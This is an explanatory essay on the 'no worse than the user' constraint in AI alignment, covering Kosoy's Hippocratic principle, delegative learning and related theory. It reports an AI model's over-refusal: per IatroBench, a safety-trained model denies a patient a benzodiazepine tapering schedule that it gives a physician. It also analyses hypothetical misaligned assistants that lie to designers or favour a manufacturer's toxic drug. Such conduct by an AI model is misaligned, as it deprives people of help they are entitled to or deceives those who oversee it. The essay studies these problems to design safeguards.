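# Does "do no worse than the human would" reduce an AI assistant to imitation?

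## The rule that an assistant must do no worse than its user

An AI assistant can leave its user worse off than if she had done the work herself, because it misreads what she wants or takes an irreversible step. One proposed safeguard, the no-worse-than-the-user constraint, requires the outcome to score at least as high as the one she would have reached alone, by some stated measure and according to somebody's stated beliefs. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for learning systems, proposed a version that uses the user's own beliefs to compare the outcomes. She named it the Hippocratic principle.

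The constraint belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Its appeal is clear, but it might limit an assistant to imitating its users, because people presumably act as well as they know how and the assistant must do no worse by their standards.

### A shared keyboard

Kosoy's work assumes an unusual arrangement in which the user and the assistant take turns acting. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, illustrates it in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* with a keyboard whose keys the user can press by hand and the assistant can press through software. At each step the assistant either acts itself or delegates, which means that it hands the next action back to the user and observes what she does and what happens.

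At a shared keyboard, the question of whether the assistant did what the user would have done has an exact answer. Byrnes contrasts this with a person and a robot who cook onion soup together. The robot moves a robot arm while the person moves a human arm, so there is no straightforward way to ask whether the robot did what the person would have done.

The user and the assistant each have a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a user moving her firm's customer records to a new server might, at a certain point, have a 70% chance of starting the transfer, a 29% chance of checking the backup first, and a 1% chance of wiping the old disk by mistake. Her policy across all situations is the baseline for judging whether the assistant does worse than she would. Imitation means choosing actions with the same probabilities as she would, so a perfect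 imitator would also wipe the disk 1% of the time.

To compare two policies, we calculate the expected value of each by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The comparison can depend on whose probabilities we use. Suppose a quick way of copying the records saves ten minutes when it works and loses an hour when it fails. The user thinks the chance of failure is one in ten, so she expects the quick method to save three minutes on average (nine gained, six lost). The assistant has read the error log and thinks the chance is one in two, so it expects an average loss of twenty-five minutes. Declining the quick method is therefore better by the assistant's estimate but worse by the user's.

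### Traps, and learning to stay out of them

The wiped disk, if it held the only copy, is a trap, meaning an action or state whose damage nobody can undo later. Kosoy brought a human into the arrangement because of traps. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two actions. As long as the learner takes action *a*, it earns a reward of 1 every round. The first time it takes action *b*, it enters a state where it earns nothing forever, whatever it does. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and every algorithm does badly in at least one of them. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

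Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from numerical rewards, have mostly worked around the difficulty by assuming that the world contains no traps or by letting the learner start afresh after each attempt. Plaut and two co-authors had already complained, in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Kosoy makes the harsher observation that the algorithms with the usual guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, and so sooner or later enter every trap they encounter. This makes them unsuitable for flying a spacecraft or treating a surgical patient, unless they can learn in a simulation instead.

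Kosoy points out that for any task a person can already perform, the person has the missing knowledge. In delegative reinforcement learning, the assistant draws on that knowledge by watching the user. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each a joint guess about how the world responds to actions and how the user behaves. At intervals it picks one hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. It takes an action only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the user might take that action in the same situation. Otherwise, it delegates the choice to the user. The assistant updates the probabilities with everything it observes and removes hypotheses that become very unlikely.

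The check keeps the assistant safe because Kosoy assumes that the user never enters traps, so an action the user might take is not a trap. Byrnes at first described the assistant as keeping to actions it had seen the human perform. Kosoy corrected him, saying that it keeps to actions it is "fairly confident the human could do" in that situation. The correction matters in practice because an assistant that first had to watch the user in every situation would need more lessons as the number of situations grew. Under Kosoy's rule, the need for lessons grows with the number of hypotheses instead.

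The assistant also does not need the user for long. When the planning horizon grows ten-thousandfold, Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows about tenfold. Her bound on the total reward lost, compared with the best possible policy, grows about a thousandfold, so the bound on the loss per step shrinks.

An assistant of this kind already differs from an imitator, as shown by a toy example that Kosoy gave in the discussion beneath an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). The user has three actions, of which one springs a trap, one earns nothing and one earns a point. She almost never springs the trap, but she picks the rewarding action only slightly more often than the useless one, so she collects about half of the available reward. An assistant that always delegates collects the same half. Kosoy's learner delegates for a while, notes which action the user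 favours, and then always takes that action, which earns it nearly all of the reward. It takes only actions that the user might take, but it doesn't copy how often she takes them. The gain comes entirely from the user's sloppiness, however, and the learner could improve much less on a user who made full use of what she knew.

### What the user has to be like

These guarantees rest on the user, and over four years Kosoy asked less and less of her.

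In the 2017 post, the user knows how the world works and what counts as reward, while the assistant knows neither. She can make mistakes, but the best action must always be the one she is most likely to take, and her chance of stepping into a trap must shrink as the planning horizon lengthens. Kosoy called the assumption "quite strong".

Kosoy relaxed the requirement that October in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (2017), and the 2019 paper keeps the relaxed form. The user must stay out of traps and must have at least a small chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. Someone who picks at random among harmless options qualifies. The assistant must now observe the reward itself, because it can no longer infer the best action from what the user does most often. Kosoy still judged the requirement unrealistic for actual humans. It assumes the user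 can avoid every catastrophe unaided, but she wanted such a system to prevent catastrophes that its user could not. When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Kosoy was then a research associate, announced the 2019 paper in *New paper* (2019), it also conceded that the models contained many unrealistic simplifications.

A variant from November 2017, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, partly addresses the difficulty. The user may lose long-term value at a limited rate while a catastrophe is imminent, and must behave sanely again only once the danger has passed.

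The 2021 work makes assumptions that Kosoy ranks as "weaker still", since it allows that the user may walk into traps. This breaks the old safety argument, as Byrnes shows with a game of Russian roulette. Suppose the assistant delegates to the user, who plays a round and survives. An assistant permitted to do anything she might do could now sign her up for round after round. It is no longer possible to guarantee that traps will be avoided, but one can still guarantee that failure will be no likelier with the assistant than without it, which is the no-worse-than-the-user constraint. Kosoy's example algorithm satisfies this constraint by quantilization, a random choice from the best-scoring fraction of what the user might do. The user still has to be good at estimating her own risk of failing soon.

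The comparison with the user therefore replaced a stronger guarantee once researchers could no longer assume that the user was safe. Plaut and colleagues also measure their learner against a human, a "mentor" who may be far from optimal. They assume that the learner can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones, and they prove that its average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help both fall towards zero over time. The theorem allows the learner to outperform the mentor but doesn't guarantee that it will. In practice the learner reaches the mentor's level by trying to follow the mentor's policy, and Plaut and colleagues themselves note the resemblance to imitation learning. In 2019 Kosoy had guaranteed near-optimal results from an imperfect user, but she had to assume a finite number of situations and a user who was never unsafe.

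### The case for the rule and the objection to it

Kosoy's reason for wanting the rule, which Byrnes quotes, concerns a choice the user faces. The user can run an assistant that satisfies the rule, or keep thinking about other designs. She would keep thinking if left to handle matters alone, so the baseline already includes that option. By her own beliefs, the assistant scores no lower than the baseline, so running it is at least as good as holding out for something better.

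The argument is sound but narrow. The user has to know that the constraint holds, and if her judgement is poor, the guarantee is no better. The argument also doesn't compare the assistant with any other finished design she could use instead. The guarantee would still matter a great deal to people worried about dangerous AI. A commenter on Byrnes's post added that if an assistant sped up alignment researchers' work and caused no more danger than they would have caused themselves, they could use it to build better assistants. That plan needs an assistant that achieves more than its user would have, and the objection is that the rule excludes such an assistant.

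A user already does what she thinks best, so no policy can beat hers by her own beliefs. If a rule forbids the assistant from doing worse by those same beliefs, it allows only policies that she rates as equal to her own. The assistant might as well copy her, and any knowledge it has that she lacks is wasted.

If the objection is right, the constraint collapses, which could mean either of two things. The assistant may behave just as the user would, with the same probability of taking each action. Or it may behave differently but achieve no more than she would. For example, she would have copied the customer records in alphabetical order and the assistant copies them by date, but the job gets done equally well. Someone watching the assistant's actions would soon recognise the first case as imitation, but could mistake the second for initiative until somebody compared the results.

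Two options that the user rates as equal can still differ in how well they serve her. If she is indifferent between two backup servers and the assistant has reason to think one is failing, the constraint allows it to pick the sound one, which saves her data. Even plain imitation may be useful, because the assistant does her work for her. A comparison of policies misses this benefit because a policy doesn't specify who carries out the actions.

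Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends on whose beliefs are used to judge each case, what is compared with what, and when. The bare rule leaves these details open. The choice of beliefs can matter a great deal, as the quick copying method showed. The
comparison can also score assistant and user from the same starting point, or only from the state the assistant has reached. Plaut and colleagues warn against scoring only from the learner's present state. A learner already in Hell would then count as a success, because every action open to it there is equally bad.

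The user can judge the assistant's whole policy before it runs, or she can judge each action as the assistant takes it. In the error log example, she may gladly approve in advance a policy of reading the log and dropping the quick method if the log looks bad. But if she had to judge the assistant's refusal to use the quick method at the moment it happened, without having seen the log, she would call it a mistake.

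## A user who already does what she thinks best

The collapse argument fits into a short proof. Let V(π) be the expected value of a policy π, calculated from the user's own beliefs before anyone starts the task. Call the user's policy *u* and the assistant's policy *a*. The proof needs three premises:

- The user optimises. None of the policies open to her has a higher V than *u*.
- The assistant has the same options. In every situation it can take the actions she could take, and no others.
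- The user credits the assistant with no extra information. As far as she knows, its choices depend only on things that she can see as well.

If the assistant has only the user's actions and information, she could have followed its policy *a* herself. Since *u* is the best policy available to her, V(*a*) ≤ V(*u*). The no-worse-than-the-user constraint requires V(*a*) ≥ V(*u*), so V(*a*) = V(*u*). The constraint therefore permits exactly the policies that she rates equal to her own.

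The assistant has to imitate her if *u* is the only policy with the top score, but it can choose among the top-scoring policies if there are several. A designer might also allow a small slack ε, so that V(*a*) can lie anywhere from V(*u*) − ε to V(*u*). This lets the assistant do slightly worse than *u*, as judged by her beliefs, but not better, because *u* already has the top score.

If an optimising user sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same situation, she must rate them equal, since otherwise she could raise her score by always taking the better one. The user who wipes the old disk by mistake 1% of the time is therefore not an optimiser, and the proof doesn't apply to her.

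No published text seems to set out this whole argument, so the version above is a reconstruction. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved something close to it in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a human orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Both have the same goal, but only the human knows it, so the robot has to infer it from her orders. Milli and colleagues proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human is rational, meaning that she always orders the best action.

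One half of the proof shows that a robot would gain nothing by disobeying a rational human. After each order, the robot can discard every hypothesis about her goal under which the order would have been a mistake. The order is the best action under every remaining hypothesis, so it is also the best on average.

In their model, the rational human orders the action that really is best, so her robot loses nothing by obeying. The user in the collapse argument does what only seems best to her, and she may be badly misinformed, so an assistant that copies her repeats her errors.

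### Judging a plan and finding one

Most people don't optimise most tasks, partly because good plans are hard to find. A van driver with twelve deliveries can make them in about 479 million different orders. She can work out the length of any one route by adding up a dozen or so distances, but she can't try every route. If an assistant finds a shorter route than she would have, it has done better by standards she fully accepts. Her beliefs about the distances already imply that the new route is shorter, so the constraint permits it.

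When a commenter questioned her 2021 proposal, Kosoy suggested that one might think of the user as good at evaluating plans but bad at searching for them, which would give the user a reason to delegate the search. She cited P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproven claim that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. But she gave two reasons not to rely on this difference. Users sometimes seem to be bad at evaluating plans too. And if an assistant learns what the user wants by treating the user's actions as attempts to get it, the assistant has to assume the user is good at searching.

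If the assistant assumes that the user searches poorly, it will have trouble inferring her tastes from her choices. Suppose the driver takes the coast road every day although the inland road is faster. Her choice is evidence that she likes the coast only if she knows about the inland road. An assistant that assumes she searches badly can't easily tell whether she does know about it, and may move her to the faster road when she was enjoying the coast. If it assumes she searches well, it can learn her tastes from her choices, but then it has no failed searches to correct.

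Milli and colleagues take a middle position. They also study a human whose mistakes follow a regular pattern, in which the probability that she orders an action rises exponentially with its value. Their robot can learn her goal from such orders, and in the long run it obeys only orders for the best action. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually improve on her orders, but it learns more slowly because they are noisier evidence. On average, the best robot never scores lower than an obedient one. This also guarantees doing no worse than the human, but the guarantee rests on the robot's beliefs instead of hers, and it holds only if the robot's model of her is right. They found that if the model omits something she cares about, she can be better off with a robot that simply obeys.

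Kosoy preferred to assume that the user is good at both evaluating and searching, and that the assistant has actions and observations that the user lacks. The user then optimises, so any improvement has to come from the assistant's extra actions or information. The commenter agreed that this was a better model but still didn't want an AI to use it to infer human values.

Kosoy counts the results of long calculations as extra information. If the assistant can consult a powerful computer, it learns things that follow from what the user knows but that she has no time to work out. The van driver's shorter route is an example. Standard probability theory handles such information badly because it treats people as already knowing everything their beliefs imply. Kosoy thinks a formal treatment would need infra-Bayesianism, a framework for uncertainty that no single set of probabilities can express.

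### Options that only the assistant has

A user and an assistant who share a keyboard are not necessarily equally fast or precise. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes imitation as doing what the user would do if she operated the AI by remote control, and considers the objection that she might operate it badly. Robotic control systems already do jobs that would be very difficult for a person steering the robot by hand.

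Suppose a doctor has to choose between treatments A and B for a patient, and exactly one of them is right. She gives A a 60% chance and B a 40% chance, so on her own she would choose A. A third treatment, C, requires adjusting the dose every few seconds, which a machine can do but she can't. She thinks C would work 80% of the time if properly adjusted. Her own policy scores 0.6 and an assistant that gives C scores 0.8, so the constraint permits C, even though the assistant knows nothing about the patient that she doesn't.

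Extra options can also make delegation less attractive. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call the acts available to an agent its "reach", and point out that an agent with greater reach also faces different decisions. It may be able to use manipulation, or get into high-stakes automated negotiations that a human never would. A user could trust the assistant to choose well in any given situation and still do better to keep the job herself, because the assistant would get into worse situations.

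We account for this danger if we judge the assistant's whole policy in advance, because V covers everything that follows from the policy, including the situations it leads to. We would miss it if we checked each action only from the situation already reached.

### A test result the user has not seen

In a variant of this example, treatment C is unavailable, but the assistant has a test. Whichever treatment is right, the test identifies it 90% of the time. The doctor knows how accurate the test is, but only the assistant sees the result. The table shows the probability the doctor assigns to each combination of right treatment and test result.

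| | Test names A | Test names B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| B is right | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

If she judges in advance, she compares the policy of following the test, which scores 0.9, with her own policy of always giving A, which scores 0.6. The constraint permits the assistant to follow the test, and it treats about ninety of every hundred patients correctly instead of sixty.

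If she judges each action as the assistant takes it, without seeing the test result, she can rely only on her original beliefs. Giving A scores 0.6 and giving B scores 0.4, so the constraint forbids B, and the assistant has to give A every time, as she would have done. The test indicates B for 42 patients in a hundred, and 36 of those need B but don't get it.

The user, her initial beliefs, the assistant and the test are the same in both cases. The constraint reduces the assistant to imitation only because of when the user applies it and what she knows then.

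One remedy is to show her the test result before she judges. If the result is B, she then thinks B has an 86% chance of being right, so the constraint permits it. If she knows that the assistant always follows the test, she doesn't need to see the result, because she can infer it when the assistant tries to give B. Judging each action therefore reduces the assistant to imitation only if her beliefs stay fixed while it works. An automatic check that compares every action with a stored copy of her opinions would have this effect.

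Such a check would still stop an assistant that misread the test, or never ran it, from giving B. If the user approves in advance, she relies on her belief that the assistant will do what she expects, and the constraint doesn't require her to look again.

The doctor's preference for following the test is an instance of a general result. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if a person can make a free observation before she chooses, her expected utility is at least as high as if she chose without it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 work to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

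The table illustrates the proof. Without the test, the doctor has to choose the same row for every patient, so she adds up each row and takes the larger total, which is 0.60. With the test, she can choose the better row in each column, which gives 0.54 + 0.36 = 0.90. The total with the test can never be lower, because she can always choose the same row in both columns.

The test result raises her expected utility only if it might change her choice. If the test were right just 55% of the time, A would still be the better choice when the test indicated B, so the test would be worth nothing to her. An assistant that followed it anyway would score 0.55, which the constraint would forbid.

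Good's theorem shows how an assistant with more information can improve on a user who already does what she thinks best, which the collapse argument seems to rule out. The doctor makes the best choice her information allows, but she would still expect to do better with more information. She couldn't have followed a policy that responds to the test, so her not following it doesn't show that she rates it lower than her own.

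But the theorem holds only if the observation has no drawbacks of its own and making it doesn't change whether any of the available acts would succeed. A biopsy that delays treatment for a week could fail both conditions. The person must also expect to update her beliefs correctly and then choose whatever looks best. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and turns to the presuppositions behind the proof. In Good's theorem, the person who makes the observation also makes the choice. Here the assistant does both for the doctor, so she also has to trust it to respond to the result as she would want.

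### Trusting the assistant with the decision

The philosophers Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) study this kind of trust in *Deference Done Better*. They propose that deferring to an expert means being willing to give the expert power of attorney. For any decision she might face, the person expects to do at least as well by letting the expert's opinions settle it as by choosing any of the options herself. The paper calls this condition Value.

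For a single decision and a user who optimises, the inequality behind Value is the same as the no-worse-than-the-user constraint, judged in advance. It doesn't reduce the expert to an imitator, because the expert's choice can depend on facts the user doesn't know. The doctor, who is the user here, can choose "give A" or "give B", but she can't choose "give whichever is right" because she doesn't know which one that is.

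Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called Total Trust. The condition applies to every quantity, such as a patient's chance of recovery, and every threshold. If the person learned only that the expert's estimate was at or above the threshold, her own estimate would have to be at or above it too. The expert doesn't have to be certain of being right, or even of deserving her trust.

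They also describe an expert who fails the condition. The person thinks two possibilities are equally likely, and whichever is true, the expert is 80% confident of the other. If she lets the expert choose between two even one-dollar bets, one on each possibility, she is sure to lose a dollar, but if she chooses herself, she breaks even on average. An influential older principle of deference counts her as deferring properly to this expert, which is one of their reasons for tying deference to decisions.

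A misaligned assistant could behave like that expert. Suppose the doctor believes with probability *q* that the assistant is aligned and follows the test, and otherwise that it is misaligned and does the opposite, giving the right treatment only 10% of the time. She then expects letting it act to score 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, which equals her own score of 0.6 when *q* is 0.625. If she is less confident than that, the constraint forbids the assistant to act on the test, even if it is in fact aligned.

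The threshold rises with her confidence in her own choice. If she thought A was 85% likely to be right, *q* would have to be about 0.94. If she were more than 90% sure of A, even being certain that the assistant is aligned wouldn't be enough, because always giving A would beat always following the test.

If the user doubts that the assistant is aligned, she can use the inequality only as a test before she switches the assistant on, because a misaligned assistant wouldn't obey it as an instruction. The test is only as good as her estimate of *q*.

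The constraint requires much less trust than Value does, because it has to hold only for the task at hand. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if a person would delegate every decision in a sufficiently rich set, she must expect that, once she learns what the agent believes and wants, it will share every strict preference she has between acts. Few assistants could meet that standard, but a person can reasonably delegate one kind of decision to an agent whose opinions she doesn't fully share.

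Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a bet on rain. The person thinks rain is 50% likely. She knows the agent's estimate will be 60% if it is going to rain and 40% if it isn't, so the agent is far less confident than it should be. Someone will offer a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. Whatever the price, she does at least as well by letting the agent decide as by deciding herself. But suppose the ticket costs 90 cents and she learns the agent's estimate is 60%. She now knows it will rain and wants the ticket, while the agent turns it down.

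The agent therefore satisfies the constraint if the user judges in advance, and breaks it if she judges the refusal when it happens. In the treatment example, judging each action went wrong because she knew less than the assistant. Here she makes better use of the agent's estimate than the agent does, and she would be right to overrule it. Judging in advance gives the assistant more freedom, but it can commit the user to choices she could have improved on.

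She could also limit what the assistant can influence. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider a designer who must decide which facts about patients to reveal to an AI that may be aligned or misaligned. In their opening example, a risky treatment would help 40% of patients. Treating someone who needs it scores 1, treating someone who doesn't scores −1, and leaving a patient untreated scores 0. If the designer knows nothing more, the best choice is to treat nobody, which scores 0.

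The designer then gives the AI a fact that divides the patients into a group of 40% and a group of 60%. In both the best case and the worst case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, the AI reports this and the designer scores 0.4. In the worst case, the AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie is consistent with everything the designer knows. The designer treats the whole larger group, where nobody needs it, and scores −0.6. If the designer gives the best case a weight of *q* and the worst case a weight of 1 − *q*, consulting the AI beats treating nobody only when *q* is above 0.6.

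Fudenberg and Liang show that the designer can reduce the risk by telling the AI less. If 25% of patients need the treatment and the AI learns only a fact that singles out 1% of patients, it can cause the mistreatment of at most that 1%. The worst possible score is then −0.01, so a constraint with a slack of 0.01 would permit this even for a user who was certain that the AI was hostile. However, a friendly AI could also help no more than 1% of patients. *Friend or Foe* considers a single decision and an AI that is either wholly aligned with or wholly opposed to the designer, so its results don't cover an assistant that acts many times or shares only some of its user's aims.

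### When the user rates two options equal

Even where all three premises hold, an assistant can satisfy the constraint without imitating the user. Suppose a doctor thinks two drugs are equally good and tosses a coin to choose between them. One of them is toxic, and she doesn't know it. An assistant that imitates her also gives each drug half the time, so about fifty patients in a hundred get the toxic one. By her beliefs, every other split scores the same, so an assistant bound only by the constraint may give the toxic drug to nobody, or to all hundred.

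The outcome depends on what else guides the assistant, because the rule lets it choose freely between options the user rates equal. If it tries to make the patients well and has evidence of the toxicity, it gives everyone the safe drug and does much better than an imitator. If the manufacturer of the toxic drug trained it to favour the company's products, it can poison every patient without breaking the rule. The constraint can therefore be more useful than imitation but weaker as a safeguard.

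A perfect imitator rarely does anything the user would rarely do, even if it is harmful in a way she has never thought of. But the constraint protects her only from harms she would recognise given her own beliefs. Imitation still offers only modest protection, since it leaves half the patients with the toxic drug.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced algorithm trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that all six fail. Their conclusion doesn't automatically extend to an assistant that merely does no worse than the user would. Such an assistant may follow a plan that the user rates equal to her own but would almost never have chosen, so her usual behaviour doesn't show that the plan is safe.

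Exact ties may be uncommon, but slack has a similar effect. In the example of treatments A and B, each one-percentage-point increase in the chance of giving B without consulting the test lowers the score by 0.002, so a slack of 0.01 lets the assistant give B to a random 5% of patients, for any reason or none. If the slack applies to each action separately, the losses can add up. When an assistant falls short by 0.01 on each of a thousand patients, ten fewer of them get the right treatment, by the doctor's own estimate. If the slack applies to the policy as a whole, the total loss can't exceed ε.

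A tie can also end while the assistant is at work. Once patients begin to fall ill, the doctor no longer thinks the drugs are equally good. If she judges each action by her current beliefs, the constraint then forbids the toxic drug. But if the poison acts slowly, the assistant may have given it to every patient before the first one shows a symptom, whereas an imitator would have given it to about half.

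## Kosoy's Hippocratic principle of 2021

If a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two drugs, one of them secretly toxic, the plain constraint doesn't protect her patients, because she rates every split between the drugs as equal. Kosoy's formula protects them better because it compares the assistant with the user separately in each possible world, and a gain in one can't make up for a loss in another.

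In slightly condensed notation, Kosoy requires that, for every T:

average over υ, weighted by ζ, of [V(u, υ, T) − V(a, υ, T)]⁺ ≤ ε

- υ is a universe, a full hypothesis about how the world responds to actions, how the user would behave in it and what she values.
- ζ is the assistant's prior, the probability it gives to each universe before it starts.
- T is the event at which we measure the outcome. It has to happen sooner or later, whatever anyone does.
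- V(u, υ, T) is the expected value, from the user's point of view, of the state at T if she handles the task herself in universe υ. V(a, υ, T) is the same quantity with the assistant in charge.
- The raised plus sign marks the positive part, which turns any negative number into zero.
- ε is a small number, the largest average loss that the principle tolerates.

To apply the formula, we calculate the assistant's shortfall in each universe by taking how well the user would do on average and subtracting how well the assistant would do. If the assistant would do better, the shortfall counts as zero. The average shortfall over all the universes must be at most ε.

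The user's policy can differ between universes, but the assistant must use the same policy in all of them because it starts without knowing which universe it is in. For example, if the user knows whether a patient is allergic to a drug, she avoids the drug in exactly the universes where the allergy exists, and the assistant has to match her there, if necessary by delegating to her.

Since the requirement covers every T, the assistant can't fall behind the user now and catch up later. Suppose it moves the customer records by a method that takes the server down for a minute, while the user's slower method never does. Let T be the first moment the server is down, or midnight if it stays up. The assistant's work is then scored when the server goes down, and the user's at midnight, when the job is finished. The assistant passes only if the user values a server that will be back in a minute almost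 as highly as a finished job. V therefore has to reflect what she expects to follow from a state as well as what she already has.

### Gains in one world and losses in another

The coin-toss example has two universes, which the doctor thinks are equally likely. The first drug is toxic in the first universe, and the second drug is toxic in the second. The score is the share of patients who get the safe drug, so the doctor scores 0.5 in both universes. An assistant that always gives the first drug scores 0 in the first universe and 1 in the second. Its average is also 0.5, so the plain constraint allows it. In Kosoy's formula, its shortfall is 0.5 in the first universe and 0 in the second, which averages to 0.25. If ε is 0.01, the assistant can give either drug to at most 52% of patients.

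Replacing negative numbers with zeros never lowers an average. So if we replace ζ with the user's own beliefs, every assistant that satisfies Kosoy's formula also satisfies the plain constraint with a slack of ε, and the collapse proof applies to it under the same three premises. The formula also removes some of the freedom that ties allowed, and an assistant with no information of its own comes very close to imitation.

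### Whose probabilities count

In words, Kosoy asks that the assistant not be expected, according to the user's beliefs, to make things worse than the user would. But her formula weights the universes by ζ, which she defines as the assistant's prior. The user's viewpoint enters the formula only through what the user values and how the user would act.

Suppose the assistant knew from the start, from the manufacturer's records, that the first drug is toxic. Its prior then gives all the weight to that universe. The formula therefore permits giving everyone the second drug, which has no shortfall, and forbids giving everyone the first, which has a shortfall of 0.5. If the prior instead uses the doctor's even odds, both policies have an expected shortfall of 0.25, and the assistant has to stay near her coin toss.

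The formula as written gives the assistant far more freedom, but its protection is only as good as the assistant's prior. If someone had mislabelled the records, the assistant could poison every patient and still satisfy the formula. Using the user's beliefs instead guards against that mistake, but wastes whatever the assistant knew beforehand that she didn't. The assistant can still use what it learns on the job. For example, a policy of running a reliable toxicity test and then giving the safe drug has no shortfall in either universe, so both readings permit it.

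Kosoy's argument for running such an assistant instead of waiting for a better design relies on the user's own beliefs. It would also hold if the user trusted the assistant's probabilities enough to adopt them.

### The 90% test under two descriptions

The choice between one universe and several can decide a case even when the user and the assistant share the same beliefs. An example is the case of the doctor who gives treatment A a 60% chance of being right and the assistant whose test is right 90% of the time. Kosoy doesn't discuss this example, and the figures here come from applying her formula to it.

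Suppose first that the two possibilities are two universes.

| | Doctor gives A | Assistant follows the test | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is right (60%) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B is right (40%) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The expected shortfall is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so under a bound of 0.01 the assistant may not follow the test, even though following it raises the chance of the right treatment from 60% to 90%. For a test with accuracy *p*, the expected shortfall is 0.6 × (1 − *p*), so the assistant may follow the test only if the test is right at least about 98.3% of the time.

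Now suppose everybody knows that 60% of patients need A and 40% need B, and the next patient's type is random. There is then only one universe, in which the doctor scores 0.6 and the assistant 0.9, so there is no shortfall and the assistant may follow the test. It could even follow a test that was right only 61% of the time.

The doctor's probabilities are the same under both descriptions, though they express her ignorance of a fixed fact in the first and a known frequency in the second. Kosoy's statement of the principle doesn't specify which facts belong in the universe and which count as luck, so a designer has to decide, and that decision can change the verdict even if nobody's beliefs about the patient change.

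Even the stricter description doesn't reduce the assistant to imitation. The assistant can follow the test for one patient in six, chosen at random, and give A to the rest, which uses the whole bound of 0.01 and raises the score to 0.65. If it can run a second, independent test, it does much better by giving B only when both tests name it. Where A is right, both tests are wrong just 1% of the time, so the expected shortfall is 0.006. The assistant now treats 91.8% of patients correctly, more than it would by following a single test. This is the highest score possible with two such tests, so the constraint doesn't lower the score here. It makes the assistant collect stronger evidence before it departs from what the doctor would have done.

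### Delegating everything

A much easier way to satisfy the principle is for the assistant to always delegate. The user then takes every action, so the two values are equal in every universe and the shortfall is zero. Unlike an imitator, the assistant doesn't need to know how the user behaves.

A rule that counts only losses relative to what people would manage alone can't distinguish this assistant from a useful one. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading AI models sixty clinical scenarios and scored the 3,600 responses separately for harm from errors and harm from omissions. According to Gringras, a heavily safety-trained model will give a physician the full schedule for coming off benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, but refuse it to the patient who needs it, although the clinical facts are identical. The refusal leaves the patient where she would have been without the model,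 so such a rule doesn't count it as a loss.

Kosoy therefore specifies the assistant as maximising the user's expected utility, with the inequality as a constraint. The assistant doesn't know the user's utility function, so it averages over the universes in its prior. Always delegating is permitted, so the best permitted policy scores at least as high as delegation by the assistant's own estimate. It scores higher whenever the assistant can find a safe enough improvement, and Kosoy offers an example algorithm to show that such improvements exist. In the doctor's case, the assistant runs a second test to get more patients well, though the inequality doesn't require one.

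### Counting harm person by person

If a universe fixes everything, including how this particular patient would respond to each treatment, the expected shortfall equals expected harm as Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) define it in *Counterfactual harm*. They compare each outcome with the outcome under a default action, which here is the user's policy, and add up the losses without subtracting the gains.

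An earlier proposal had the same aim but ignored the size of any loss. Bordley (2009), in *The Hippocratic Oath, Effect Size, and Utility Theory*, suggested that a physician should choose the treatment most likely to leave the patient no worse off than no treatment would.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the people the second one kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero. If we count each patient's response as luck, Kosoy's formula doesn't distinguish between the treatments, because both beat the 50% survival rate of untreated patients. It distinguishes between them only if the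 patient's response is part of the universe.

The expected improvement over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. Someone who maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of harm if the benefit is slightly larger. To prevent this, Richens and colleagues subtract an extra penalty of λ for each unit of harm, whereas Kosoy caps the harm.

They also describe an assistant that manages an investment for Alice. She has put in $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply her stake by up to twenty, make a clever trade she doesn't know about that adds $10 whatever the market does, or cancel the investment and return her $80. If it maximises expected return, it multiplies the stake by twenty, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. If it penalises variance, it never makes the clever trade, and with a large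 enough penalty it shrinks or cancels her investment, because the penalty doesn't distinguish losses the assistant causes from losses the market would have caused anyway. If it penalises harm, it multiplies the stake when λ is low and makes the clever trade when λ is high. With these figures, it switches at a λ of about 12.

The $10 trade leaves Alice better off in every outcome, so it satisfies even a rule with ε set to zero. An assistant can therefore do better than its user without any risk of doing worse, provided it has an option she didn't know about.

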